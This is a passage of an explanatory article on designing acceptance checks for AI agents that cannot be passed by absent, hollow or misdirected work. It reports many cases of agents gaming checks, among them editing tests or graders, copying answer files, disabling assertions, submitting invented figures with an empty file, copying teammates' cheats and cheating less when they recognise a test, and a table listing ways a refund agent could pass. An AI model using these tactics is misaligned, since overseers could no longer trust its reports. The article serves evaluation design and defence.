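# Writing acceptance criteria for AI agents that cannot be met vacuously

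## How an acceptance check can be passed by doing nothing

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a shell, files or a payment system. An acceptance criterion states what the agent's output or behaviour must satisfy to be accepted. A check is the procedure for deciding whether the work meets the criterion. It can be a test program, a formal contract, a second language model acting as judge, or a human reviewer. Papers also call a check a gate, a verifier, a grader or an oracle. A check can look sound and still accept work that was never done.

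*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a catalogue of 69 automated tasks, each with an agent, a check and a limit on attempts. In one task, the agent must repair a ledger whose transactions do not reconcile. The check tested whether total debits equalled total credits and whether every transaction had a category. An agent could meet both conditions by deleting every transaction, since debits and credits would both total zero and no transaction would lack a category. The task's instructions forbade deleting rows, but the check did not test for missing rows, and the task had shipped in three releases before the authors noticed.

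### Why an empty ledger passes

A statement about every member of a collection is false only if some member breaks it. An empty collection has no members, so any such statement about it is true, or what logicians call vacuously true. In a blank ledger, it is true that every transaction has a category and also true that every transaction lacks one. The balance condition holds too, because each side has no amounts to add and so totals zero.

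Bhardwaj and colleagues define a vacuous check, borrowing the term from model checking, a branch of formal verification where researchers met the problem decades ago. Let P be the condition a check evaluates, and ∅ the state in which the work is absent or empty. The check is vacuous if P(∅) is true.

So an agent can pass any vacuous check without doing any of the task. For example, an agent could delete the files it was supposed to produce or repair. This would break no access rule, because it is allowed to write to those files. The work would then be in state ∅, and P(∅) is true by assumption, so the check would pass on the first attempt and the record of the run would look like that of a real success. Actual agents may never behave this way, but the check would not reveal it if one did.

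An agent can often pass a check without doing anything. Suppose an agent must decide 200 refund requests, of which the written policy grants 120 and refuses 80. If the criterion is that every refund the agent issues is one the policy allows, an agent that never opens the queue passes because it issues no refunds. A stricter-looking check might compare the payment record for each request with the correct final record. The idle agent still gets 80 of the 200 right, because a correct refusal leaves the payment record unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) documents the same flaw in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, where an agent that does nothing passes some tasks where the correct response is to refuse the customer's request.

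Automatic repair tools were passing tests by deleting functionality before language-model agents existed. These tools, from the 2010s, generated patches for faulty software and kept those that made the test suite pass. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2016) recounts a study of three such tools on 105 defects and functionality changes. Each tool found correct patches for two or three of the 105, and the three found patches that passed the tests but were wrong for 16, 8 and 24. Most of the passing patches amounted to a single deletion of functionality. The test suites were not vacuous in the strict sense, since an empty program would have failed them, but they did not exercise the functions the patches removed.

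A ban on deletion would not have solved the problem, because sometimes the right repair is to remove something. Researchers built a tool called Kali that could only remove functionality, to see how far removal alone would go. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) describes a PHP bug for which Kali's patch was equivalent to the developers' fix.

### Why careful reading misses the fault

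A reviewer who reads the ledger check one line at a time will approve it. Each line is correct, since debits should equal credits and transactions should have categories, but neither line requires that there be any transactions.

The agent is not always the cause of a vacuous pass. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examines formal clauses that people write to restrict who may do what in a computer system. A clause counts as sound if it blocks no request that the system ought to grant, so a clause that applies to no request at all is sound. Twelve of 113 clauses applied to no request. One policy sentence restricted "Registered Private Receivers", but all 16 private receivers in the data were unregistered, so three independent and faithful translations of the sentence each produced a clause that restricted nobody. Comparing the clause with the sentence would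 have found no error.

A check can also filter out the items it is meant to examine. Another task in the catalogue of Bhardwaj and colleagues was meant to catch invented legal citations. Its check built a search pattern from the abbreviations in a reference file of known law reporters (the published series in which courts' decisions appear), scanned the document for matches and verified each match against the file. In their test, the document cited a fabricated case in a reporter missing from the file. The pattern did not match, so the check examined no citations, found no invalid ones and passed the document. A fabricated citation is more likely than a real one to name a reporter missing from the file, so the check is more likely to skip fabricated citations than real ones.

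The definition by P(∅) fits this last case awkwardly, since the document was there and full of text. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, defines a vacuous pass more broadly, as an acceptance given while some comparison or coverage that the check was supposed to perform was absent, bypassed or never really examined. Hill's verifier recomputed published figures from an evidence file. An outside engineer declared a figure of 9999 where the true one was 3, replaced the evidence with a file containing only the four characters "null", and updated the file's fingerprint to match. The verifier had nothing to recompute from, so it found no mismatch and passed. Hill concludes that a report of "nothing bad found" has meaning only once someone has shown that the detector can catch a problem.

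In test code the fault takes two forms. One puts the assertion, the statement that fails the test if it is false, inside a loop:

```python
for entry in ledger:
    assert entry.category
```

With an empty ledger the loop body never runs, and the test passes because no assertion failed. The other form collects failures and then asserts that there are none:

```python
missing = [e for e in ledger if not e.category]
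assert not missing
```

This assertion is outside any loop, so it always runs, but it still passes when the ledger is empty because the list of failures is then empty too.

The loop form is one kind of what software researchers call a rotten green test, which passes while containing an assertion that never executes. Such tests arise easily because test software commonly treats a test that has reported no failure as passed, as *Rotten Green Tests in Google Test* points out. *Rotten Green Tests* (Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues, 2019) found 294 among 19,905 tests in mature projects written in the language Pharo, some of them at least five years old. *RTj* (Martinez, Etien and colleagues, 2019) found 427 in 26 of 67 popular Java projects. In most of those, the assertion was in a conditional branch that never ran, but one, from Alibaba's Sentinel project, looped over a list that was always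 empty. *Rotten green tests in Java, Pharo and Python* (Aranega, Delplanque and colleagues, 2021) uncovered bugs that such tests had been hiding.

These counts leave out the collecting form because its assertion does execute. Bhardwaj and colleagues scanned the 2,811 test functions of their own software and found 14 whose assertions all depended on a collection that nothing had shown to be non-empty. When they stopped the software from registering any tools, three security tests still passed, including one meant to confirm that no tool accepts a file path. One of the 14 tests was only hours old, and its author had spent that day fixing the same fault elsewhere. It used the collecting form, which the first version of their scanner also missed.

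### False accepts and false rejects

A vacuous check makes one of the two errors open to any check. It can pass defective work, or it can refuse sound work.

| | Check passes the work | Check refuses the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is defective** | False accept | Correct refusal |
| **Work is sound** | Correct pass | False reject |

The false-accept rate, α, is the share of defective work that the check passes. The false-reject rate, β, is the share of sound work that it rejects. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a check that rejects everything has an α of zero and a check that passes everything has a β of zero.

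The two rates also have different denominators. Bhardwaj and colleagues had one test set of 38 deliberately defective pieces of work and no sound ones. They could truthfully have reported zero false rejects, but only because there was no sound work to reject, so they entered "not measured".

The share of accepted work that is bad differs from α because it also depends on how much bad work comes in. Suppose a check passes 10% of defective work (α) and rejects 5% of sound work (β), and judges 1,000 pieces. If 100 are defective, it passes 10 of those and 855 sound ones, so about 1% of what it accepts is bad. If 900 are defective, it passes 90 of those and 95 sound ones, so nearly half of what it accepts is bad. A single α can also mislead by averaging over kinds of defect. A check may catch almost every wrong entry in a ledger and still pass an empty ledger every time. The rates for real checks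 have to be measured.

### Work with no single right answer

Vacuous checks would be rarer if every task came with an answer key, because comparing an empty ledger with a correct, non-empty one would show that they don't match. But much agent work has no answer key. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes open-ended tasks as ones where many different outputs can be valid and each may satisfy only part of the request, so no single deterministic criterion captures success. Without a key, it is natural to write a check as a list of faults the work must not have, such as an unbalanced total, an uncategorised entry or a refund outside the policy. Missing work passes this kind of check because it has none of the listed faults.

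Agents act on the world as well as producing text. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies checks that judge both the files an agent delivers and the changes it makes to its environment.

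Where an answer key does exist, applying it too strictly causes valid solutions to be rejected. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected one. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming issues, accepts a patch if it passes a set of tests. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The screening led to a selection of 500 tasks, but a year later 26 of those still had tests that accepted wrong patches.

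Zhang and colleagues therefore require a check both to fail work that does nothing or only claims success and to pass correct work that differs in form from the expected solution. These requirements can conflict, because a check loose enough to accept every good answer may also pass when there is no answer at all.

### Absent, hollow and misdirected work

Work can fall short in three ways that call for different remedies. It may be absent, hollow (the right form with no substance), or misdirected (substantial, but not what anyone wanted).

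An agent can get a perfect score for an empty submission. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that was asked to summarise a book chapter, but read the chapter and then stopped. The benchmark's own validity test marked the empty submission invalid, yet the scoring program gave it a perfect score. The authors saw no attempt to exploit anything. When they rescored the submission with the validity test enforced, the score fell to zero.

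*BIABench* (2026), a benchmark of image-analysis tasks from biology, tests for absent and hollow work separately, using two artificial submissions. One is an empty folder, and the other holds only a report describing a complete analysis, with no output files. Both received an outcome score of zero on every task. A check that accepted the report as evidence would have been self-attested, meaning that the party being judged supplies the value that decides the verdict. Hollow work fools other evaluations more easily. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) identifies output that merely looks correctly formatted as a common source of mistaken passes in agent benchmarks.

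An existence obligation requires a stated amount of work to be present before anything else about the work counts. It rules out absent work but may still accept hollow work. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that one of their checks accepted a data-processing agreement that had every required heading but no text under any of them. Misdirected work can pass even a check for empty sections. In the same catalogue, a confidentiality agreement passed although the clause under the required heading negated the obligation.

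At the refund desk, the work is absent if all 200 requests are still unopened in the queue. The work is hollow if the agent has produced 200 decision records, each marked "reviewed under policy", without reading a request or moving any money. The work is misdirected if the agent has given reasons for all 200 decisions and made the payments, but followed a version of the policy that the company withdrew last year.

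### Four kinds of check

Writers of acceptance criteria for agents can choose from four main kinds of check. A property-based test checks a statement that must hold for every valid input by trying it on many generated inputs. A formal contract states, in a language a program can evaluate, what must hold before, during and after an action. A rubric lists weighted criteria in plain language, and a language model acting as judge scores the output against them. In sampled human review, people examine part of the work and use it to estimate how much of the rest is defective.

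## How agents exploit gaps in the checks they are optimised against

An agent that does nothing can pass a vacuous check by accident. An agent under pressure to pass is more likely to find the gap, and it can find much narrower ones too. Scoring well on a check without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. The agent need not intend to deceive, because any process that selects work by whether it passes will keep unsound work that passes over sound work that fails.

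### Three sources of pressure

Developers commonly train agents by reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, a check scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This adjustment depends only on the score, so if an attempt passes by interfering with the tests, interference becomes more likely, just as good programming would have.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models on 1,461 hard programming problems. The reward came from a leaky check, which ran the agent's code together with the tests, so a submission could alter the reported result. A stricter check, not used in training, ran the agent's solution in isolation and compared its answers with the expected ones. In one version, the instructions described the known ways of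 interfering with the tests, and passes on the leaky check rose while passes on the strict check stayed near zero. Instructions that forbade interference delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it. In another version, the instructions did not mention interference and the models had only read documents about how test software works, but the leaky pass rate still rose above the strict one in all four models.

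Training reinforces whichever shortcuts pass the checks. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) reviewed how one of its coding models behaved on its training tasks. The model passed 60% of attempts overall, 72% of those in which it had fetched an existing solution, and 41% of those in which it had tampered with the grading software. Training on those results would favour fetching, though the association was weak. The team then filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored how the agent reached its answers. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of passes achieved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the rate of clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

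Work can also be optimised against a check without changing the model, when someone generates several attempts and keeps the one with the best score, or retries until one passes. One task in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. A search program asked an agent for repeated attempts and kept the one that passed the most visible tests. One attempt was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of a hidden set. Another was essentially a 2,900-line table of the correct outputs for the visible tests. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search program kept it. Retrying also gives a defective attempt more chances to pass by luck.

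The third source of pressure is feedback during the task. An agent reads why its work failed and revises it, and each failure message reveals more about what the check examines. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues showed models code from a teammate that had learned to interfere with tests. After seeing three samples, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 interfered in 0.8% of its first submissions. When the researchers returned the error messages from failed submissions and let the model try again, it interfered in 14.5% of those cases. The two figures cover different tasks, because only failed tasks went on to further rounds, and those were probably harder. Even so, an evaluation of first submissions alone would have found almost no interference by GPT-5.5.

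### What the check leaves unexamined

Gaps differ in what the check leaves out. Suppose a company tests its refund agent on 200 requests. It compares the agent's decisions on a sample of 20 with a file of correct decisions, and reads the agent's log for the other 180. The agent could pass in several ways without doing the job.

| Left unchecked | How the refund agent could pass |
|---|---|
| The test or grader files | It changes the file of correct decisions to match its own |
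| Inputs beyond the visible ones | It answers the 20 samples correctly and refuses everything else |
| Parts of the request that no test touches | It decides every request correctly but never pays the customers |
| The origin of the answer | It copies decisions from a spreadsheet that a clerk left in a shared folder |
| The agent's own report | It logs "policy consulted" for requests it never opened |

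An agent that can edit its tests or the grading software can change its own result. The Qwen Team's model altered tests in 3.7% of attempts and grading software in 8.3%. Restoring the original test files before grading is a simple defence against test edits. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, searched its old evaluation logs for cheating. CAISI found that five models had edited test files while working on SWE-bench tasks, but the edits never succeeded because the scoring system uses this defence.

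The compiler table was an extreme case of exploiting untested inputs, since it worked only on the visible programs. More often, an agent writes a rule that happens to fit the examples it can see. *The Verification Horizon* reports overfitting to visible tests in 30% of the model's attempts, more than any other behaviour on its list.

CAISI's logs also contain cases where the check tested only part of the request. In one set of tasks, an agent must exploit a particular known vulnerability in a server and prove it by causing some effect, such as making the server stop responding. The check tested only for the effect. Several models overwhelmed the server with traffic, which requires no knowledge of the vulnerability. In a SWE-bench task, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion fail when certain entries overlapped. The fix suggested in the bug report was to remove the duplicates,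 but the model disabled the assertion instead, and the tests passed.

An agent can pass a check by copying the correct answer instead of working it out. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, describes a task in which an agent had to extract matching entries from a large log file. OpenAI's o3 found the grader's list of answers in a nearby folder and copied it, which took two steps instead of the roughly eight needed to do the extraction. Whether this matters depends on what the check is for. Copying correct refund decisions from a clerk's spreadsheet is fine if a company only needs today's queue decided, but it is no evidence that the agent can handle next month's queue.

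Self-attested checks rely on the agent's own report. In another of Thaman's tasks, an agent had to train a statistical model and report its accuracy. The check required a report with three figures and a file holding the trained model. The agent, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, read the checking program and worked out that it never opened the model file. It then submitted invented figures and an empty file, and passed. The check did contain an existence obligation of a sort, but it set no minimum for the file's contents. Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated is a poor safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

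Thaman instead divides cheating into six categories, one of which is trying to crash or stall the grader. This helps the agent only if a check that doesn't finish counts as a pass, and in Thaman's benchmark it counted as a failure.

### SpecBench and the gap between visible and hidden tests

A held-out check, which the agent neither sees nor gets feedback from, can measure how far visible scores mislead. SpecBench has 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each task, the agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a visible suite averaging 59 tests, which it can run as often as its budget allows. Each task also has a held-out suite, averaging 93 tests.

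The visible tests exercise each feature separately, while the held-out tests combine those features the way a real user would. For a database, the visible tests separately cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a held-out test might need all three in a single query. The specification already requires every combination, and the authors' own solution passes both suites.

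Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap for a piece of work c as

Δ(c) = s_val(c) − s_test(c)

where s_val is the share of visible tests that c passes and s_test the share of held-out tests. The same sum works at the refund desk. Let the 20 sample requests contain 12 that the policy grants and 8 that it refuses, which leaves 108 grants and 72 refusals among the other 180. An agent that applies the policy with occasional slips might get 19 of the 20 samples right and 171 of the rest. It scores 95% on both, and its gap is zero. An agent that has stored the sample answers and refuses everything else scores 100% on the samples and 40% on the rest, a gap of 60 percentage points. Anyone choosing between the two by their sample scores would pick the second.

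Nearly all the agents in SpecBench scored close to full marks on the visible tests, so those scores barely distinguished them. The gap widened as tasks got longer. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, and found that it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The fit is loose (R² = 0.21) because some short tasks involve difficult interactions and some long ones divide neatly into parts. Zhao and colleagues attribute the widening gap to the number of possible interactions between features, which grows much faster than the number of tests of single features.

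Stronger models, as roughly measured by a general knowledge test called MMLU, had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out scores. Visible scores were similar across models, but the weaker ones had much lower held-out scores. Even the strongest still had a gap. Further searching did not reliably close it, and in several settings the worst gaps grew as the search continued.

The name "reward hacking gap" suggests more deceit than there was. In the samples inspected by hand, deliberate exploits like the compiler table were rare. Far more often, an agent had built each feature separately and the features failed to work together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Part of the advantage of stronger models may therefore be skill at a harder set of tests. Whether the cause was an exploit or poor integration matters less to someone deciding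 whether to accept the work, because the visible score was wrong in both cases.

Adding visible tests helped only sometimes. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. They infer that extra tests help when the agent could do the work but lacked the signal, and can widen the gap when the task is too hard for it.

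### How often agents cheat

SpecBench uses scores to infer cheating, whereas Thaman recorded every command an agent ran and every file it read or wrote, then classified the runs by fixed rules. Thaman's benchmark tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on realistic jobs, such as cleaning data or tracing a fault through logs. Every job could be completed without cheating. A hand check of 50 flagged runs found three false alarms, and a hand check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed cheating.

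Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero gives a rough test of the effect of reinforcement learning. The two models share an architecture and the same initial training on text, but developers then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero cheated more in all four families of task. Thaman treats this as strong evidence of an association but does not claim causation, because the models' later training differed in more than the use of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern, from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, a model built for extended reasoning, though they differ in many other ways.

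Agents also cheated more when tasks were harder to complete honestly. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits, but left the shortcuts unchanged. The median number of tool calls in successful honest runs rose from 12 to 23, and the cheating rate rose for all 13 models. It rose from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, though these changes were too small to be significant on their own.

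This helps explain why stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, while more capable models generally cheated more in a study described in CAISI's *Background*, where researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly. Skill gives a model an honest way to pass a hard but feasible task, but can only help it cheat on an impossible one. A criterion that sound work cannot meet therefore rejects good work and also leaves the agent no way to pass except a shortcut.

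Thaman found that when tasks formed a chain, cheating rose sharply at a length of five steps. The fifth step was the first one graded on held-out data, which the agent could not see, so the agent could no longer confirm that its work was right. Thaman thinks this made shortcuts more attractive, though the longer chains could also account for part of the rise. Hidden grading catches cheating that visible grading misses, but it may also give the agent more reason to cheat.

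CAISI's figures come from ordinary evaluations that nobody had designed to tempt a model. A language model searched the logs, and people confirmed each successful case. Hamin and Edelman give the share of logs in which an agent succeeded by cheating:

| Evaluation | How the agent cheated | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Looked up solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Read a later, already repaired version of the code | 0.1% |
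| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Got past the tests without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (server vulnerabilities) | Crashed the server by another route | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed cases. They also count only successes, and CAISI found that attempts were much more common. Every model tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret answer, but none succeeded. The high figure for CVE-Bench came largely from particular tasks with loopholes that several models found independently. So the rate of cheating depends on the check as well as the model. Thaman likewise found that protecting the grading files, restricting what the agent could read and verifying each step cut the average rate of cheating from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after).

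CAISI counts an unintended solution as cheating even if the model broke no stated rule and could not have known better. This definition suits anyone writing acceptance criteria, because a pass from an unintended solution is no more useful when the agent acted innocently.

### Copying a teammate's shortcut

Companies increasingly run agents in groups that share messages and build on each other's work, so wrongly accepting one agent's submission can affect work far beyond that task. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents saw a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained any submissions.

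Agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. In some experiments, Vaid changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied it when it was labelled as accepted, and most still copied it when it was labelled as rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated afterwards. Rejection discouraged copying, but agents could still learn how to cheat from the rejected work.

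The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Hu and colleagues found much more variation between models. They showed each model code from a small open-weight model that had learned to interfere with tests. Given ten samples, Claude Opus 4.7 interfered with tests in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. Both studies used programming tasks with an obvious loophole, so the percentages may not apply to a refund desk, but agents there could still pick up the behaviour from each other's work. If several agents share a case history and one closes a request by writing "duplicate" without looking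 for the original, the others can read that entry and see that it passed. Keeping rejected work out of the shared record would remove one source of examples.

A reviewer can help, but it needs to judge the work independently. Hu and colleagues asked separate models to accept or reject submissions, and these reviewers blocked most of the interference. Most of the reviewers let more interference through when they could see that the submission had passed the leaky check. The reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

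### Whether newer models have stopped cheating

By December 2026, the newest models from two developers rarely cheated in one independent test. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a figure of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and filed no report.

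InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports cheating rates of 4.1% each for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) introduced its coverage of the results with the question of whether this was the end of reward hacking.

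*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment from November that placed Claude models in a honeypot, an artificial task with a tempting shortcut built in. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line added to the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 behaves better when it recognises a test, the tests it recognises will understate how often it cheats elsewhere.

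The experiment covered one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Even without the added line, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1, which is evidence of real improvement. On peralice's wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Those two models have the same rate in Gray Swan's test, so a model's rate depends heavily on the tester's choice of scenarios.

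Two further observations by peralice count against the optimistic view. In some runs that the grading model had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2 looked honest at first because it had described its solution falsely, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. It also exploited weaknesses in the check on an ordinary programming benchmark task that had known flaws but no planted honeypot. peralice concludes that Fable 5.2 overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and has mainly become better at avoiding obvious traps.

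Anthropic's own audits also suggest that awareness of being tested affects what a model does, but not by how much. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked this awareness to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction. OpenAI gives a similar caution about an earlier model in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), writing that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

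Earlier in the year, other evaluators saw no decline in cheating. Every model that AISI tested for cheating on its hacking tasks tried to cheat, with no clear trend by capability. In one task that a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) argues that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models do so in more sophisticated ways. Both assessments predate GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2, so they don't show whether the newest models are different.

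Evidence from everyday use is limited. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents and classes 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't be used to calculate how often these problems occur because the number of runs without problems is unknown.

The low scores are good evidence that some new models cheat less in the kinds of scenario that testers build, but weak evidence about how they would handle a refund queue, where nothing marks the work as a test and no tester planted the shortcuts. A company would need sound checks even if its agents were perfectly honest, because most of the failures in SpecBench involved no deliberate exploit. If it keeps the agent that scores best on 20 sample requests, it can still choose one that gets most of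 the other 180 wrong.

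## Turning a request into criteria that require the work to exist

A company that tells an agent to "deal with the refund queue" has not said how many decisions it expects, which policy applies or what the agent may access or change. Such omissions make agents more likely to fail. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, tested coding agents on 100 tasks adapted from paid jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each starting from an incomplete client request. A task counted as done only if the software passed all of the task's acceptance tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks from the request alone, 49% after questioning a simulated client, and 75% when given the complete requirements at the start.

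Written requirements help the checker as much as the agent. Li and colleagues gave each of their 512 requirements its own acceptance tests, which nobody can do for a requirement that exists only in the client's head. A workable order for drafting is:

1. Name the deliverable and who will use it.
2. State what must exist, and how much of it.
3. State what must be true of it.
4. State what must not change.
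5. Choose evidence that the agent does not control.
6. Move every prohibition out of the prompt and into a check.

Existence comes before quality because conditions on quality alone can hold vacuously.

### The deliverable and its user

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) divide a request into four parts. The goal covers what the product is for and what counts as serving its user. The interface covers how to start the product and which outputs it must deliver. The constraints limit what the builder may change, and the resources are what the builder may use. Drafters often leave out what counts as serving the user, and then the check may examine something related to the deliverable instead of the deliverable itself.

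Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) observed this in an experiment described in *Building to the Test*. They asked two coding agents to rebuild a data table, a web-page component with sortable columns and selectable rows. Microsoft had written the original in the React programming framework, and the agents had to reproduce the table's behaviour in another framework, Angular. They had to deliver a library, which is code that other programmers can import into their own applications. The instructions asked for reusable building blocks and ruled out a monolithic demo.

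A library has no screen, so a test of its behaviour needs an application that uses it. The researchers had 222 hidden tests that operated a demo application in a browser and compared its behaviour with the original's. When the tests were available, the agents built this demo themselves and could run the tests as often as they liked, but they saw only each test's name and result. The tests were fair, since the original passed all 222.

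There were 18 runs, three for each agent under each of three conditions. The scores out of 222 were:

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 |
| Tests available, with a caution to treat them as an aid and not the goal | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 |
| Tests available, without the caution | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 |

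The run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never used them. Judging by the scores, the tests appear to have turned mediocre work into nearly perfect work in the other 11 runs with access.

Ma and colleagues then examined the code for four functions of the table: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and keyboard navigation. The 12 runs with access to the tests gave 48 cases. In 28 of them, the demo used the library. In 12, the library contained code for the function but the demo never called it, because the agent had written the same behaviour again in the demo. In the remaining 8, the library had no working version of the function. One GPT-5.5 run produced no library, only a single application file of 1,758 lines, but its closing message listed sorting, selection and resizing among the features delivered.

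To confirm that the unused code was unused, the researchers performed an ablation, in which they replaced a library function with one that does nothing and ran the tests again. One Claude run and one GPT-5.5 run had each passed all 29 tests of column resizing. Disabling the library's resizing code broke 12 of those tests in the Claude run and none in the GPT-5.5 run. Disabling each of the 12 unused functions broke no tests, while disabling each of the three used functions chosen for comparison broke some.

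All six runs without the tests produced real libraries, but each missed between 33 and 74 of the behaviours, so withholding the tests would not have solved the problem. The agents had checked their work with small tests of internal functions and had never operated the table in a browser as a user would.

GPT-5.5 left part of the library dead or absent in five of its six runs with access, and the sixth was the run that ignored the tests. Claude did so in two of six, both without the caution. The caution may have helped Claude, but three runs per condition are too few to tell, and the two sets of instructions also differed in other ways. The study covers one task and two agents, so it cannot show how common the behaviour is. The scores without access also depend on host applications that the researchers wrote by hand. The researchers corrected one of these scores from 170 to 148 after finding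 that the host had supplied behaviour the library lacked. These limits do not affect the main finding that an agent can get a perfect score when part of the library is missing or the tested demo bypasses part of it.

The evaluator should test the deliverable as its user would use it. A library's user is a programmer with a different application, so the evaluator should write a small application that imports the library and test that application, much as the researchers did for the runs without access. The evaluator should also remove the deliverable and confirm that the tests then fail. Li and colleagues did a version of this before any agent began work and found that the starter files satisfied none of their 512 requirements.

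When an agent handles refunds, the user is a customer waiting for money, so the check should start from the payment system rather than the agent's file of decisions. Someone can then blank out the decisions and rerun the checks. Any check that still passes does not depend on the decisions.

A removal test shows only that the tests depend on the part, not that the part is correct. The tests can also depend on it only slightly. In one of the comparison cases, disabling the keyboard code broke only 7 of 34 navigation tests.

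### What must exist, and how much

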